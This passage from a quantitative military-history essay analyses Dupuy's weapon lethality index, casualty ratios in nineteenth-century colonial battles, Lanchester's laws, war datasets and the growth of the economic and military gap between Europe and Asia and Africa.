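| 17th-century musket | 40 | 1 | 150 | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 110 | 1 | 100 | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century muzzle-loading rifle | 150 | 1 | 600 | 154 |
| Late 19th-century breech-loading rifle | 300 | 1 | 500 | 229 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 600 | 1 | 800 | 778 |
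| First World War machine gun | 16,000 | 1 | 600 | 12,730 |
| 17th-century 12-pounder cannon | 20 | 12 | 500 | 229 |
| Gribeauval 12-pounder, 18th century | 240 | 12 | 500 | 3,970 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 150 | 675 | 8,000 | 340,000 |

Several of the inputs are guesses. Dupuy wrote that he chose the constant in the range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". He also assumed that a cannonball would hit one man for each pound of its weight.

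The assumption of a packed target affects artillery scores most. The 75 mm gun fired fewer rounds an hour than the Gribeauval gun, which the French army adopted after the Seven Years War. The 75 mm scores higher mainly because its shell burst covered 2,700 square feet. If the men under fire stood ten feet apart, the shell would reach 27 of them instead of 675, and the gun's score would drop from 340,000 to 13,600. Armies did spread out in response to firepower from the American Civil War onwards.

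### Growth rates from 1750 to 1918

Hoffman's book divides the lethality of a weapon by the number of people who worked it. He obtained these growth rates:

| Measure | Period | Growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fire, flintlock to rifle | 1750–1911 | 0.3–1.1 |
| Range, flintlock to rifle | 1800–1911 | 1.5 |
| Lethality, flintlock to rifle | 1750–1903 | 1.6 |
| Lethality, flintlock to machine gun | 1750–1918 | 1.4–2.0 |
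| Lethality, field artillery | 1765–1898 | 4.4–5.1 |

The ranges come from uncertainty about rates of fire and crew sizes. The 5.1 per cent figure, for instance, is based on the assumption that a gun of 1765 needed 15 men and the 75 mm gun needed 6.

Hoffman used versions of the index that Dupuy published in 1984 and 1985. The 1964 values give rates of about 1.85 per cent for the rifle and 3.3 to 4.1 per cent for artillery. Both sets of values show artillery improving much faster than rifles, but Hoffman's rates imply that one 75 mm gun was as lethal as roughly 300 to 400 Gribeauval guns, while the 1964 values imply 86.

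Dupuy also checked the index against eight Napoleonic battles and eight from the American Civil War. He found that the average Civil War rifle caused 1.84 times as many casualties per battle as the Napoleonic musket, although its index was 3.3 times as high. The 1.84 figure depends on his assumption, based on scanty evidence, that small arms caused 35 per cent of casualties in the Napoleonic battles. For the Civil War, he had evidence from 144,000 wounds that their share was about 86 per cent. If the two shares were equal, his result would imply that each infantry firearm caused about a quarter fewer casualties in the Civil War than in the Napoleonic battles. He suggested that armies with rifles fought at longer distances, which cancelled much of the weapon's advantage.

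### From a growth rate to a gap

A growth rate converts into a gap between two armies if one knows the technology lag, the number of years by which one side's equipment trails the other's:

ratio = (1 + growth rate)^(lag in years)

If infantry lethality grows at 1.6 per cent a year, a 30-year lag produces a gap of about 1.6 to 1 (1.016³⁰). Artillery lethality grows at 5.1 per cent, so the same lag produces a gap of about 4.4 to 1 (1.051³⁰).

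| Growth rate | 10-year lag | 30-year lag | 60-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (rate of fire) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.6% (infantry lethality) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 5.1% (field artillery, upper figure) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 19.8 |

The artillery ratio for a 30-year lag falls to about 2.6 at the lowest rate from the 1964 values. All these ratios compare one soldier or gunner with another, so a larger army can offset them. With equal artillery, an army whose rifles are 30 years behind would need about 1.6 times as many infantrymen to match its opponent's total score.

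The formula also assumes that weapons improved by the same percentage every year, but they improved in steps as armies replaced one model with another. By the 1964 values, infantry lethality grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1750 and 1850 and by about 3.1 per cent between 1850 and 1903. A lag of 30 years therefore made little difference if both sides still had flintlocks, but if one side had magazine rifles and the other single-shot breech-loaders, the lethality ratio was 3.4 to 1.

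### What each side carried

The growth rates are for European weapons, so comparing these with an Asian or African army's weapons also requires the date of that army's weapons. Hoffman judges that Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman military technology and tactics had all fallen behind western Europe's by the late seventeenth century.

If Qing infantry in 1840 still had weapons of seventeenth-century types, the gap in hand weapons was about 2.5 to 1 on the 1964 index. The flintlock, the best infantry weapon on the list before the mid-century rifle, scores 47. Bows score 20 and matchlocks 19, so the mix of the two hardly matters. The growth formula with a lag of 140 years would give about 9 to 1, because it spreads the rapid gains after 1850 over the whole period. The gap in cannon would be about 17 to 1 if the Qing guns were of seventeenth-century types. These ratios overstate the gap to the extent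 that Chinese weapons had improved since the seventeenth century.

For African armies late in the century, the range is wider. The British guns that merchants shipped to Africa around 1800 were of low quality, so a score of 47 is generous. An army that still relied on flintlocks faced a disadvantage of at least 16.6 to 1 per man against magazine rifles. Buying single-shot breech-loaders cut this to 3.4 to 1, and buying magazine rifles removed the gap in small arms. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, British troops learned the aimed fire that surprised the Germans in 1914 from fighting Boers armed with modern rifles.

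Rifles did not close the gap in artillery. Suppose a European column has 1,000 men with magazine rifles and four 75 mm guns, for a total score of about 2.14 million. The odds against 1,000 opponents without artillery are:

| Opponents' weapon | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flintlocks | 47,000 | 45 to 1 |
| Breech-loading rifles | 229,000 | 9 to 1 |
| Magazine rifles | 778,000 | 2.7 to 1 |

In the last case, the remaining gap comes entirely from the four guns. It falls to 1.07 to 1 if the opponents stand ten feet apart.

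Artillery and ships were harder to copy than small arms because they needed more supporting skills. English village blacksmiths could make matchlocks, but Spain and France needed foreign help with cannon and warships even though both had large metal trades. When the Spanish king wanted to make cannon by the improved method of boring out a solid casting, the Swiss expert he approached had to bring a team of skilled workers. To fit copper sheathing to its warships, France had to expand its copper industry and import British workmen and machines. A government with few metalworkers could still buy finished cannon or steamships abroad, but it would then depend on foreigners for repairs, spare parts and often ammunition.

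### What the index leaves out

The index describes a weapon in ideal conditions, with a target for every shot. Dupuy defined accuracy as a quality of the weapon, so a trained soldier and a new recruit with the same rifle have the same score. Training could make a great difference. In the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, Hoffman writes, the Prussians' breech-loaders were devastating partly because the Austrians had to stand up to load their muzzle-loading rifles. Armies also took time to learn how to use new weapons. According to the 1964 report, they did not fully exploit repeating rifles and machine guns in attack until the last stages of the First World War, although they had used both in defence much earlier.

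Dupuy also ignored the supply of ammunition. At the rates in his table, 1,000 men with magazine rifles would fire 600,000 rounds in an hour, compared with 110,000 for the same number with flintlocks. An army that could not carry or replace that much ammunition would get little of the rifle's theoretical advantage. The problem affected European columns far from the coast as well as their opponents, and it made railways and pack animals as important as the rifles.

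In his later models Dupuy tried to correct for such conditions. The Dupuy Institute describes combat power in these models as the product of three terms, *P* = *S* × *V* × *CEV*. The lethality scores enter only *S*, the strength of the force. *V* stands for the circumstances of the battle. The Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) explains that *CEV*, the combat effectiveness value, combines behavioural factors. If one army has four times the other's *S* but half its *CEV*, and *V* is the same for both, its advantage in combat power is only 2 to 1.

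Even this fuller formula covers only armies that have reached the battlefield. In tropical Africa, getting there depended partly on quinine, which helped Europeans survive malaria. In China, steamships helped British forces move inland. During the First Opium War, the East India Company's steamers fought their way up the Yangtze to the canal that carried Beijing's food, towing armed sailing ships that bombarded the shore. Cutting off that supply helped Britain obtain Hong Kong, an indemnity and trade on favourable terms.

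## Casualty ratios in colonial battles and wars

In the colonial battles that historians cite most often, from less than one to about 250 Asian or African soldiers died for each soldier the European-led army lost. The table covers nine engagements and one war. Its ratios divide the opponents' losses by those of the European-led army, so a ratio below 1 means the European-led army lost more men. The ratios compare killed only, except at Plassey and Ferozeshah, where the estimates for the opponents combine killed and wounded. The figures are those historians commonly give, with ranges where they disagree.

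| Engagement | European-led army | Its killed / wounded | Opponents | Their losses | Who counted the opponents' losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, Bengal, 1757 | 3,000 | 22 / 50 | up to 50,000, most of whom did not fight | 500 killed and wounded | the British commander, Robert Clive | 7 |
| Assaye, India, 1803 | 7,000–9,500 | 428 / 1,138 | 40,000–50,000 | 1,200 killed; up to 6,000 killed and wounded | the British commander, Arthur Wellesley | 3 |
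| First Opium War, 1839–42 | 19,000 | 69 / 451 | some 200,000 mobilised | 3,100 killed, 4,000 wounded; British estimates reach 20,000 in all | historians using Qing reports; British writers | 45 |
| Retreat from Kabul, 1842 | 4,500, with 12,000 camp followers | nearly all killed or captured | unknown | unknown | nobody | – |
| Ferozeshah, Punjab, 1845 | 16,000–18,000 | 700 / 1,700 | 35,000–50,000 Sikhs | 2,000–5,000 killed and wounded | British officers | 0.8–2 |
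| Isandlwana, Zululand, 1879 | 1,800 | over 1,300 killed | 20,000 Zulus | 1,000–3,000 killed | later historians | 0.8–2.3 |
| Rorke's Drift, Natal, 1879 | 150 | 17 / 15 | 3,000–4,000 Zulus | 350–600 killed | the garrison, from bodies | 21–35 |
| Tel el-Kebir, Egypt, 1882 | 13,000–17,000 | 57 / 382 | 15,000–25,000 | 1,400–2,500 killed | British officers | 25–44 |
| Adwa, Ethiopia, 1896 | 14,500–17,700 | 6,000–7,000 / 1,400 | 73,000–120,000 | 4,000–7,000 killed, up to 10,000 wounded | European observers and later historians | 0.6–1.2 |
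| Omdurman, Sudan, 1898 | 25,800 | 48 / 382 | 35,000–50,000 | 9,700–12,000 killed, 13,000–16,000 wounded | British officers, from bodies | 200–250 |

Armies usually knew their own losses to within a few men because they called the roll after a battle. Figures for their opponents' losses are much less reliable, and in most rows they come from the side that won.

### Did the ratios rise through the century?

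The highest casualty ratios rose from 3 at Assaye to 45 in the First Opium War and at least 200 at Omdurman, but the lowest did not rise. In the 1840s, Britain beat China while losing 69 men in battle, lost an entire army in Afghanistan, and fought the Sikhs at Ferozeshah on roughly equal terms. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa only thirty months before Omdurman.

Two of the battles took place on 22 January 1879. At Isandlwana a Zulu army overran a British camp whose defenders had spread out in the open. That evening and night, other Zulu regiments attacked the supply post at Rorke's Drift, where about 150 men fired from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes. In both battles the British soldiers had the same rifle and the Zulus fought in much the same way.

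Casualty ratios changed similarly within weeks during the Sikh Wars. At Chillianwala in January 1849, British infantry advanced through scrub against Sikh guns with little preparation and lost about 2,400 killed and wounded. Sikh losses were perhaps 4,000. Five weeks later, at Gujrat, the British artillery bombarded the same army for about three hours before the infantry advanced. British losses fell to about 800, and estimates of Sikh losses range from 2,000 to 5,000.

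The wars against the Mahdist state in Sudan are the best test of whether ratios rose with time, since the opponent stayed the same for fifteen years. These figures are for killed only:

| Battle | European-led army's killed | Mahdists killed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaykan, November 1883 | nearly all of 10,000 | unknown, far fewer | below 1 |
| First El Teb, 4 February 1884 | 2,300 of 3,500 | unknown, far fewer | below 1 |
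| Second El Teb, 29 February 1884 | 30 | 2,000 | 67 |
| Tamai, March 1884 | 111 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Abu Klea, January 1885 | 75 | 1,100 | 15 |
| Suakin, December 1888 | 12 | 1,000 | 83 |
| Ferkeh, June 1896 | 20 | 800–1,500 | 40–75 |
| Atbara, April 1898 | 83 | 2,000 | 24 |
| Omdurman, September 1898 | 48 | 9,700–12,000 | 200–250 |

British-led troops had much better rifles and machine guns in 1898 than in 1884, yet the casualty ratio at Atbara was lower than at the second battle of El Teb. The two sides' tactics explain more of the variation than the improvement in weapons does. At Atbara the Anglo-Egyptian army had to storm a fortified camp, which brought its men within range of the defenders' old rifles and spears. At Omdurman the Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight. The Egyptian armies at Shaykan and the first battle of El Teb consisted mostly of badly trained conscripts and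 gendarmes, and both broke under attack.

### What a ratio implies about fighting quality

Losses depend on the size of each army as well as the quality of its soldiers, so a casualty ratio of 10 to 1 does not by itself mean that one side's soldiers were ten times as good. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations that separate the effects of size and quality in 1916. M. Osipov, a Russian, had worked out similar ones a year earlier.

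Let A0 and B0 be the numbers of soldiers on sides A and B before a battle, and A1 and B1 the numbers left afterwards. Let *a* and *b* be each side's effectiveness per soldier, meaning how quickly one soldier puts enemies out of action.

Lanchester's linear law describes fighting in which each soldier can engage only one opponent at a time, as in a line of swordsmen. Extra men have to wait their turn, so numbers do not change the rate of loss on either side. Each side's losses are then in proportion to the other side's effectiveness:

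*a*/*b* = (B0 − B1)/(A0 − A1)

This is the casualty ratio. The same law applies if both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger army fires more shots but also offers more targets.

The square law describes aimed fire, where every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Side A loses *b* × B men a minute and side B loses *a* × A. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the losses over the whole battle gives:

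*a*/*b* = (B0² − B1²)/(A0² − A1²)

Since B0² − B1² equals (B0 − B1) × (B0 + B1), the square law multiplies the casualty ratio by the ratio of the two armies' average sizes. If, for example, 2,000 men fight 1,000 equally good men until the smaller force is wiped out, the square law gives the larger force √(2,000² − 1,000²), or 1,732, survivors. The larger force loses 268 men and the smaller 1,000, a casualty ratio of 3.7 to 1 even though the two are equal in quality.

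European-led armies were usually the smaller side, so the square law generally gives their soldiers a higher effectiveness than the casualty ratio does. At Plassey the nawab of Bengal's army had seven times as many killed and wounded as Clive's, but by the square law Clive's soldiers were 117 times as effective. Most of the nawab's army stood aside, however, because his general Mir Jafar had made a secret agreement with Clive. If only 12,000 of the nawab's men fought, the figure drops to 28, which means the agreement accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent difference in quality.

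### Omdurman under both laws

Lanchester's laws count everyone put out of action, so they should use killed and wounded together. At Omdurman the Anglo-Egyptian army began with 25,800 men and lost 430. If the Mahdists began with 50,000 and lost 25,000, the linear law gives 25,000/430, or 58. The square law gives:

(50,000² − 25,000²)/(25,800² − 25,370²) = 1,875 million/22 million = 85

The estimate of Mahdist strength and the choice of losses both affect the result:

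| Losses counted | Linear law | Square law, 35,000 Mahdists | Square law, 50,000 Mahdists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed only (48 against 12,000) | 250 | 281 | 427 |
| Killed and wounded (430 against 25,000) | 58 | 51 | 85 |

Depending on these choices, one Anglo-Egyptian soldier was worth anywhere from about 50 to 430 Mahdists.

Neither law describes the battle well. The linear law's version for hand-to-hand fighting fails because hardly any Mahdists reached the main line, and its version for blind fire fails because the Anglo-Egyptian soldiers could see their targets for well over a kilometre. The square law fits the Anglo-Egyptian side better, but it assumes that the Mahdists could shoot back effectively throughout. Most of them had spears, swords or old rifles and were too far away to do much harm. They also attacked in separate bodies, so they never all fought at once.

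The laws assume that effectiveness stays the same throughout a battle, but at Omdurman it did not. The 21st Lancers, a British cavalry regiment of about 400 men, charged what looked like a small group of Mahdists and rode into some 2,500 men hidden in a dry watercourse. Twenty-one of the Lancers died within a few minutes, nearly half of the army's deaths in the battle.

The effectiveness figure is no better at predicting other battles. If the Mahdists started with 50,000 men in 1898, they would have needed at least 240,000 to beat the Anglo-Egyptian army under the square law, and 1.5 million under the linear law. Yet about 40,000 Mahdists had destroyed an army of 10,000 armed with modern rifles at Shaykan. Poor training, low morale and thirst in the desert had weakened that army.

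Lanchester's square law also performs poorly on better-documented battles of the twentieth century. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that, with constant effectiveness, the side with the initial advantage keeps it to the end. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) finds that a modified version of the law fits daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima more closely than the original. *Lanchester combat models* argues that a poor fit is to be expected, because the constant slaughter the equations describe leaves little chance to keep accurate records, and well-recorded battles were more likely a series of small engagements.

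Historical battles also contradict one of the square law's main predictions. The law predicts that attackers suffer fewer casualties when more of them assault the same defenders, because they defeat the defenders sooner. In the earlier example, an attacking force of 3,000 would lose 172 men instead of 268. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, a study of simulated combat, cites an analysis of historical battles in which attackers' casualties rose with their numbers.

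Lanchester's equations are still useful for showing how far numbers can distort a casualty ratio. At Adwa, 7,900 of the 17,700 men on the Italian side were killed or wounded, against 13,500 of 100,000 on the Ethiopian side, a casualty ratio of 1.7 in Italy's favour. By the square law, each soldier on the Italian side was about 12 times as effective as an Ethiopian soldier. Ethiopia still won because, by the same law, its advantage in numbers could overcome a gap in effectiveness of up to about 32 to 1. The figure of 12 is little more than an illustration, because the calculation probably overstates how many Ethiopians fought at any one time, and the Italian brigades lost touch with each other and fought separately.

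### Errors in the counts

Colonial armies had reasons to inflate the number of enemies they killed and seldom could check it. Sarkees (2023), in the Correlates of War guide *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, notes that states often made little or no attempt to record deaths among non-state opponents. States could also have political reasons to understate these deaths. Soldiers and civilians were often hard to tell apart, so many historians' totals include both.

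Casualty counts for the same war can differ widely, as they do for the Zulu rebellion of 1906. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, an appendix to an article by the political scientist Paul MacDonald, lists estimates of about 1,400 Africans killed from magistrates, 2,300 from the militia, and 3,000 to 4,000 from the historian Shula Marks, who also counts 24 white dead. The ratio is therefore between 58 to 1 and 167 to 1, excluding Africans who died on the government's side. Much of the killing was also not ordinary combat. The militia massacred Africans at Izinsimba, where it placed machine guns around a gorge before dawn, closed the escape routes and took no prisoners.

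Some claims about enemy deaths are doubtful even for single battles. General Cathcart claimed to have killed 500 Sotho at Berea, in southern Africa, in 1852. The appendix treats that figure as inflated and also discounts Russian claims of Khivan deaths in Central Asia in 1873.

Whether a ratio counts only the killed or also the wounded matters because armies with surgeons and stretchers saved more of their injured. At Omdurman the ratio of Mahdist to Anglo-Egyptian losses is 250 to 1 for killed but 58 to 1 for killed and wounded. The Anglo-Egyptian army had eight wounded for every man killed, while the Mahdists had only about one. Part of this difference may be real, since shells and expanding bullets killed more often than spears. Anglo-Egyptian troops also killed some of the wounded as they advanced. But nobody counted the Mahdists who walked or crawled away, so the number of Mahdist wounded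 is a guess.

Disease killed far more soldiers than the enemy did in many colonial wars, but casualty ratios usually leave it out. Between July and December 1840, about 450 British soldiers died of disease in the garrison at Zhoushan, an island off the Chinese coast, more than six times as many as died in battle during the whole First Opium War. In Madagascar in 1895, the French lost about 25 men in combat and nearly 6,000 to disease, mainly malaria. They lost roughly a third of their soldiers, though a ratio based on combat deaths would make the victory look easy.

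Casualty ratios also leave out prisoners and shipwrecked crews. During the First Opium War, more than 280 people from two British ships wrecked off Taiwan died in captivity or were executed by the Qing, four times the number of British battle deaths in the war. Most of the dead were Indian sailors and camp followers.

Most "European" armies in Asia and Africa contained more local soldiers than Europeans. Indians made up about two-thirds of Clive's men at Plassey and 3,800 of the 4,500 soldiers who left Kabul. Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers made up 17,600 of the 25,800 men in the Anglo-Egyptian army at Omdurman and 57 of its 83 dead at Atbara. The casualty ratios therefore compare two armies, one of which had European officers, weapons and money, rather than individual European soldiers with Asian or African ones.

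Whether historians treat an army as European can also depend on whether it won. Valentine Baker at the first battle of El Teb and William Hicks at Shaykan were both British officers commanding Egyptian troops. Their defeats usually appear in accounts of Egyptian weakness, while Omdurman counts as a British victory, although two-thirds of the winning army was Egyptian or Sudanese.

Battles, whether victories or defeats, become famous because they were unusual. The median ratio for the seven victories in the Sudan table is Ferkeh's 40–75 to 1, and Omdurman's was roughly three to six times as high. Adding the two defeats lowers the median to Atbara's 24 to 1, so a writer who treats Omdurman as typical overstates the usual ratio in these wars about tenfold. Isandlwana, a British defeat, was no more typical of British battles in Africa than Omdurman was.

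MacDonald's list of colonial wars includes 29 that began in the 1890s, among them Dutch, Portuguese and Spanish campaigns that general histories seldom mention. The famous battles of Adwa and Omdurman belong to only two of these wars.

### The two war datasets

Two collections of data try to cover all wars above a certain size, which removes the bias towards famous cases but introduces other biases. The Correlates of War list of extra-state wars, which Sarkees describes, contains 163 conflicts between 1816 and 2007 in which a recognised state fought outside its borders against an opponent that was not a recognised state. It gives the battle-related deaths on both sides where known. The political scientist Jason Lyall built the other collection, Project Mars, for his book *Divided Armies* (2020). According to Our World in Data (2025), a website of long-run statistics, it covers 252 conventional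 wars between 1800 and 2011, with 229 belligerents.

The figures in Project Mars and the Correlates of War cover different causes of death. Our World in Data describes the Project Mars figures as combatant deaths from fighting alone. The Correlates of War figures also include combatants who died of disease and starvation, according to Baselight's *History Of War (COW, 2020)*, which reproduces and describes the data. For the French campaign in Madagascar, the first method would give French losses of about 25 and the second nearly 6,000.

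The extra-state list has its own selection problem, because it includes a war only if at least 1,000 combatants on all sides together died in battle within twelve months. If a European-led army lost 20 men, the war qualifies only if its opponents lost at least 980, a ratio of 49 to 1. If the opponents lost 300, a ratio of 15 to 1, the war is left out. Among wars in which European-led armies lost few men, the list therefore includes only the most lopsided.

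An older version of the rule had the opposite effect. Correlates of War originally required 1,000 deaths a year on the recognised state's side alone, so it selected wars that went badly for that state or at least killed many of its troops. The 1982 list had only 51 wars. The current list has 163, of which 129 are additions, including some more recent wars and some that new research uncovered. Most of the additions would probably have failed the old test, which suggests that the colonial power suffered fewer than 1,000 deaths a year in the typical colonial war on the current list.

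Another rule removes some of the most extreme ratios. If the opponents had not organised for war beforehand, the event counts as a massacre unless they inflicted at least 5 per cent as many deaths as they suffered, which limits the ratio in such cases to 20 to 1. The rule does not apply to the Mahdists at Omdurman, who inflicted 0.4 per cent as many deaths as they suffered, because their army was organised for war.

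The ratios in the data are still uncertain. Sarkees writes that some figures for opponents' deaths are judgments based on the size of their armies. In such cases the casualty ratio partly reflects an assumption about what fraction of an army dies. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, found irregularities in the project's death figures large enough to distort trends over time. Some wars are also missing. The appendix to MacDonald's article adds 18 cases, including the British South Africa Company's wars against the Ndebele in 1893 and 1896. Company police and volunteers did most of the fighting in the 1893 war, which may be why the Correlates of War list omits it, though it included some of the most one-sided machine-gun battles of the decade.

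Project Mars gives low and high estimates of the number killed in each war. *The Decline of Conventional War* (Spagat 2023) reports that the median war in the data killed 4,200 on the low estimates and 7,300 on the high ones, counting all sides. The Mahdists lost more men in one morning at Omdurman than all sides lost in the median war. The high figure is about 1.7 times the low one. If the European-led army's own losses are well known, nearly all of that uncertainty is about its opponents' losses, and the casualty ratio is uncertain by at least the same factor.

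Spagat also shows that leaving out colonial wars changes how frequent war appears to have been in the nineteenth century. The Correlates of War list of wars between recognised states includes none in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia for that century. In that list, wars broke out less often in the nineteenth century than in any later period, whereas in Project Mars they broke out more often. Spagat's criticism does not apply to the extra-state list, which includes the colonial wars, but many studies of war have used only the list of wars between states.

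Lyall uses the data to explain why some armies did worse than others. His main measure is the loss-exchange ratio, the number of enemy soldiers an army killed for each soldier it lost. He compares it with an index of inequality within the army before the war. Each ethnic group in the army scores 0 if the state treated its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminated against them and 1 if it repressed them. The index is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's share of the soldiers. An army with half its men from a group treated as full citizens, 30 per cent from a group facing discrimination and 20 per cent from a repressed group scores 0.35. Lyall found that armies with higher scores were more likely to lose more men than they killed, and that more of their soldiers deserted or changed sides.

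Lyall's cases include the Mahdist state, which fought at Omdurman. Its second ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, favoured his own Baqqara people from the west over the peoples of the Nile. In 1897 his troops sacked the town of Metemma and killed many of its Ja'alin inhabitants, and survivors joined the Anglo-Egyptian side. If Lyall is right, some of the difference between the Mahdists' victories in 1883–84 and their defeats in the 1890s came from the way the state treated its own people. The evidence is a correlation, and an army's inequality score depends on how a historian classifies groups long after the event. But equipment alone does not easily explain casualty ratios that ranged from below 1 to over 200 against the same opponent.

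### Wars won at a poor ratio

A side can lose more men than its opponent and still win. Britain lost about 7,900 soldiers killed or dead of wounds in the South African War of 1899–1902, compared with roughly 4,000 Boers killed, yet it annexed both Boer republics. Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05 but probably lost 55,000 to 60,000 men killed or dead of wounds, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 for Russia. Ethiopia lost more men than Italy at Adwa if the wounded are included, but Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence within eight months.

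The share of each army lost is a better guide to these outcomes than the ratio between the losses. Britain sent about 450,000 men to South Africa over the whole war and lost under 2 per cent of them in combat, while the Boers lost about 5 per cent of their roughly 88,000 fighters. At Adwa, about 5 per cent of the Ethiopian army was killed, compared with more than a third of the Italian side. But these shares do not explain every outcome, because a government may give up a colonial war while most of its army is intact.

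Many colonial powers also won by means that counts of battle deaths leave out. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, found that three-quarters of the states that fought colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in wars between states, and that they were more likely to do so when their opponents used guerrilla tactics. During the Zulu rebellion of 1906, government forces burned more than 7,000 huts in the Maphumulo district alone and left 30,000 people homeless. In the South African War, the British army burned Boer farms and moved the families into camps, where about 26,000 Boer women and children died. At least 15,000 Africans died in separate camps. These deaths greatly outnumber the combat deaths on both sides, and they helped end a war that Britain was winning only slowly on the battlefield.

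## How fast the gap opened

Doubling times let us compare how fast gaps measured in different units grew. If a ratio between two societies rises from R₁ to R₂ in T years, it doubles every T × ln 2 ÷ ln(R₂ ÷ R₁) years. In the Bairoch index that Macmillan reprints, Britain's industrial output per head was 2.7 times China's in 1800 and 16 times in 1860, so the ratio doubled about every 23 years on average.

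The same formula gives these results for the other ratios, from fastest to slowest:

| Measure | Period | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head, Britain ÷ India | 1800–1860 | 2.7 | 21 | 20 |
| Industrial output per head, Britain ÷ China | 1800–1860 | 2.7 | 16 | 23 |
| GDP per head, Britain ÷ China (Maddison) | 1820–1913 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 56 |
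| Tax revenue per head, England ÷ China | 1578–1776 | 2.9 | 26 | 63 |
| GDP per head, Britain ÷ China (Broadberry and colleagues) | 1800–1850 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 78 |
| GDP per head, Britain ÷ India (Maddison) | 1820–1913 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 78 |
| Military spending, Britain ÷ China | 1840–1911 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 90 |

The gap in industrial output per head opened two to four times as fast as the gap in income. The doubling times for Britain's lead over China and India are too close to rank, because rounding in Bairoch's index allows 20 to 27 years for China and 17 to 23 for India. Part of the speed comes from an estimated decline in Asia's industrial output per head. If China's had stayed at its 1800 level, Britain's lead over China would still have doubled every 30 years.

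The income gap did not suddenly start growing faster with industrialisation. In the figures of Broadberry and colleagues, Britain's lead over China grew at a rate that would double it in 74 years between 1700 and 1750, in 120 years between 1750 and 1800, and in 78 years between 1800 and 1850. Comparing the richest countries with the poorest gives a somewhat faster pace. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, put the ratio of their incomes at about five in 1820 and more than thirty in 1950, which implies a doubling every 50 years or less. But the richest and poorest countries were not the same ones at both dates, and 1950 is well after the colonial conquests.

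The military spending figures are the weakest. The last row is based on the assumption that the Qing armed forces received half of the government's revenue in both years. If indemnities had cut that share to a quarter by 1911, Britain's lead that year would be 6.8 to 1 and the doubling time would be 40 years.

British military spending was also slow to grow. By Hoffman's figures, which leave out debt payments, it averaged 1,262 tonnes of silver a year in the 1780s, 1,084 in 1835–44 and 2,811 in 1855–64. The figure for the 1780s comes from a different source from the later two, and the £14 million or so that Britain spent on its forces in 1840 was worth about 1,650 tonnes, well above Hoffman's average for 1835–44. So Britain fought the First Opium War with a military budget at most about a third larger than sixty years earlier. Spending then more than doubled in twenty years, partly because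 of the Crimean War.

### Weapons

The lethality index compares European weapons with earlier European weapons, so it measures how fast those weapons improved, not how fast the gap with Asia and Africa opened. At Hoffman's rates, the lethality of an infantryman's weapon doubled every 44 years between 1750 and 1903, and that of field artillery every 14 to 16 years between 1765 and 1898. Some naval weapons improved faster. Hoffman reports that the range of torpedoes rose fiftyfold and their speed nearly eightfold in the half-century before the First World War, so their range doubled about every nine years.

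The gap grew at these rates only if the other side's weapons did not improve. If European weapons improved at a constant rate, an army that always bought thirty-year-old weapons would stay behind by a constant ratio. Qing infantry came close to the case of no improvement, since their weapons changed little between the seventeenth century and 1840. African rulers who replaced flintlocks with breech-loading rifles in the 1870s and 1880s narrowed the gap in small arms, but the gap in artillery continued to grow.

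The index also exaggerates how fast battles between well-matched armies changed. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) reports that Dupuy found average daily casualty rates fell over the long run while lethality rose, especially steeply after the mid-nineteenth century. An army that had never faced the new weapons was likely to lose far more men until it learned to spread out and take cover.

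Scholars disagree about when the military gap began. Hoffman suggests that the Ottoman lag may go back as far as 1572, when Venetian gunfounders judged that cannon captured at the naval battle of Lepanto were too poor to reuse unless they were melted down with better metal. The historian Gábor Ágoston considers the European advantage over the Ottomans minimal until at least the late seventeenth century. For China, the scientist Peter Turchin, in a review of Hoffman's book, dates the European lead in weapons to 1700 or perhaps even 1800. Depending on which of these dates is used, the gap was between about 40 and 270 years old by the First Opium War.

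### Land under European control

By Hoffman's count, the European share of the world's land rose from 35 per cent in 1800 to 84 per cent in 1914, a doubling time of about 90 years. The count includes former colonies but leaves out Antarctica and the Ottoman Empire's lands outside Europe.

A stricter count would drop the independent republics of the Americas, which covered about 22 per cent of the world's land in 1914 and about 2 per cent in 1800. Without them, the figures are 62 per cent for 1914 and 33 per cent for 1800. Removing Europe as well leaves 54 and 25 per cent. The share is also smaller when measured by population, because much of the land was thinly settled. In 1913 the possessions of the Western powers covered about 48 per cent of the world's land but had 31 per cent of its people.

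Most of the territory in the 1800 figure was in the Americas and Siberia. Hoffman accepts that the Europeans' advantage was often biological, particularly in the Americas, where the diseases they brought killed much of the population. The land Europeans ruled in Africa and in southern and south-eastern Asia grew from only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's total in 1800 to about 27 per cent by 1914. It therefore doubled every 24 to 30 years, close to the pace at which the gap in industrial output per head grew.

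This weakens the argument, at least for Asia and Africa, that Europeans had conquered much of the world before they industrialised. But measuring conquest by area gives little weight to Bengal, a small, very populous region that had come under British control by 1765.

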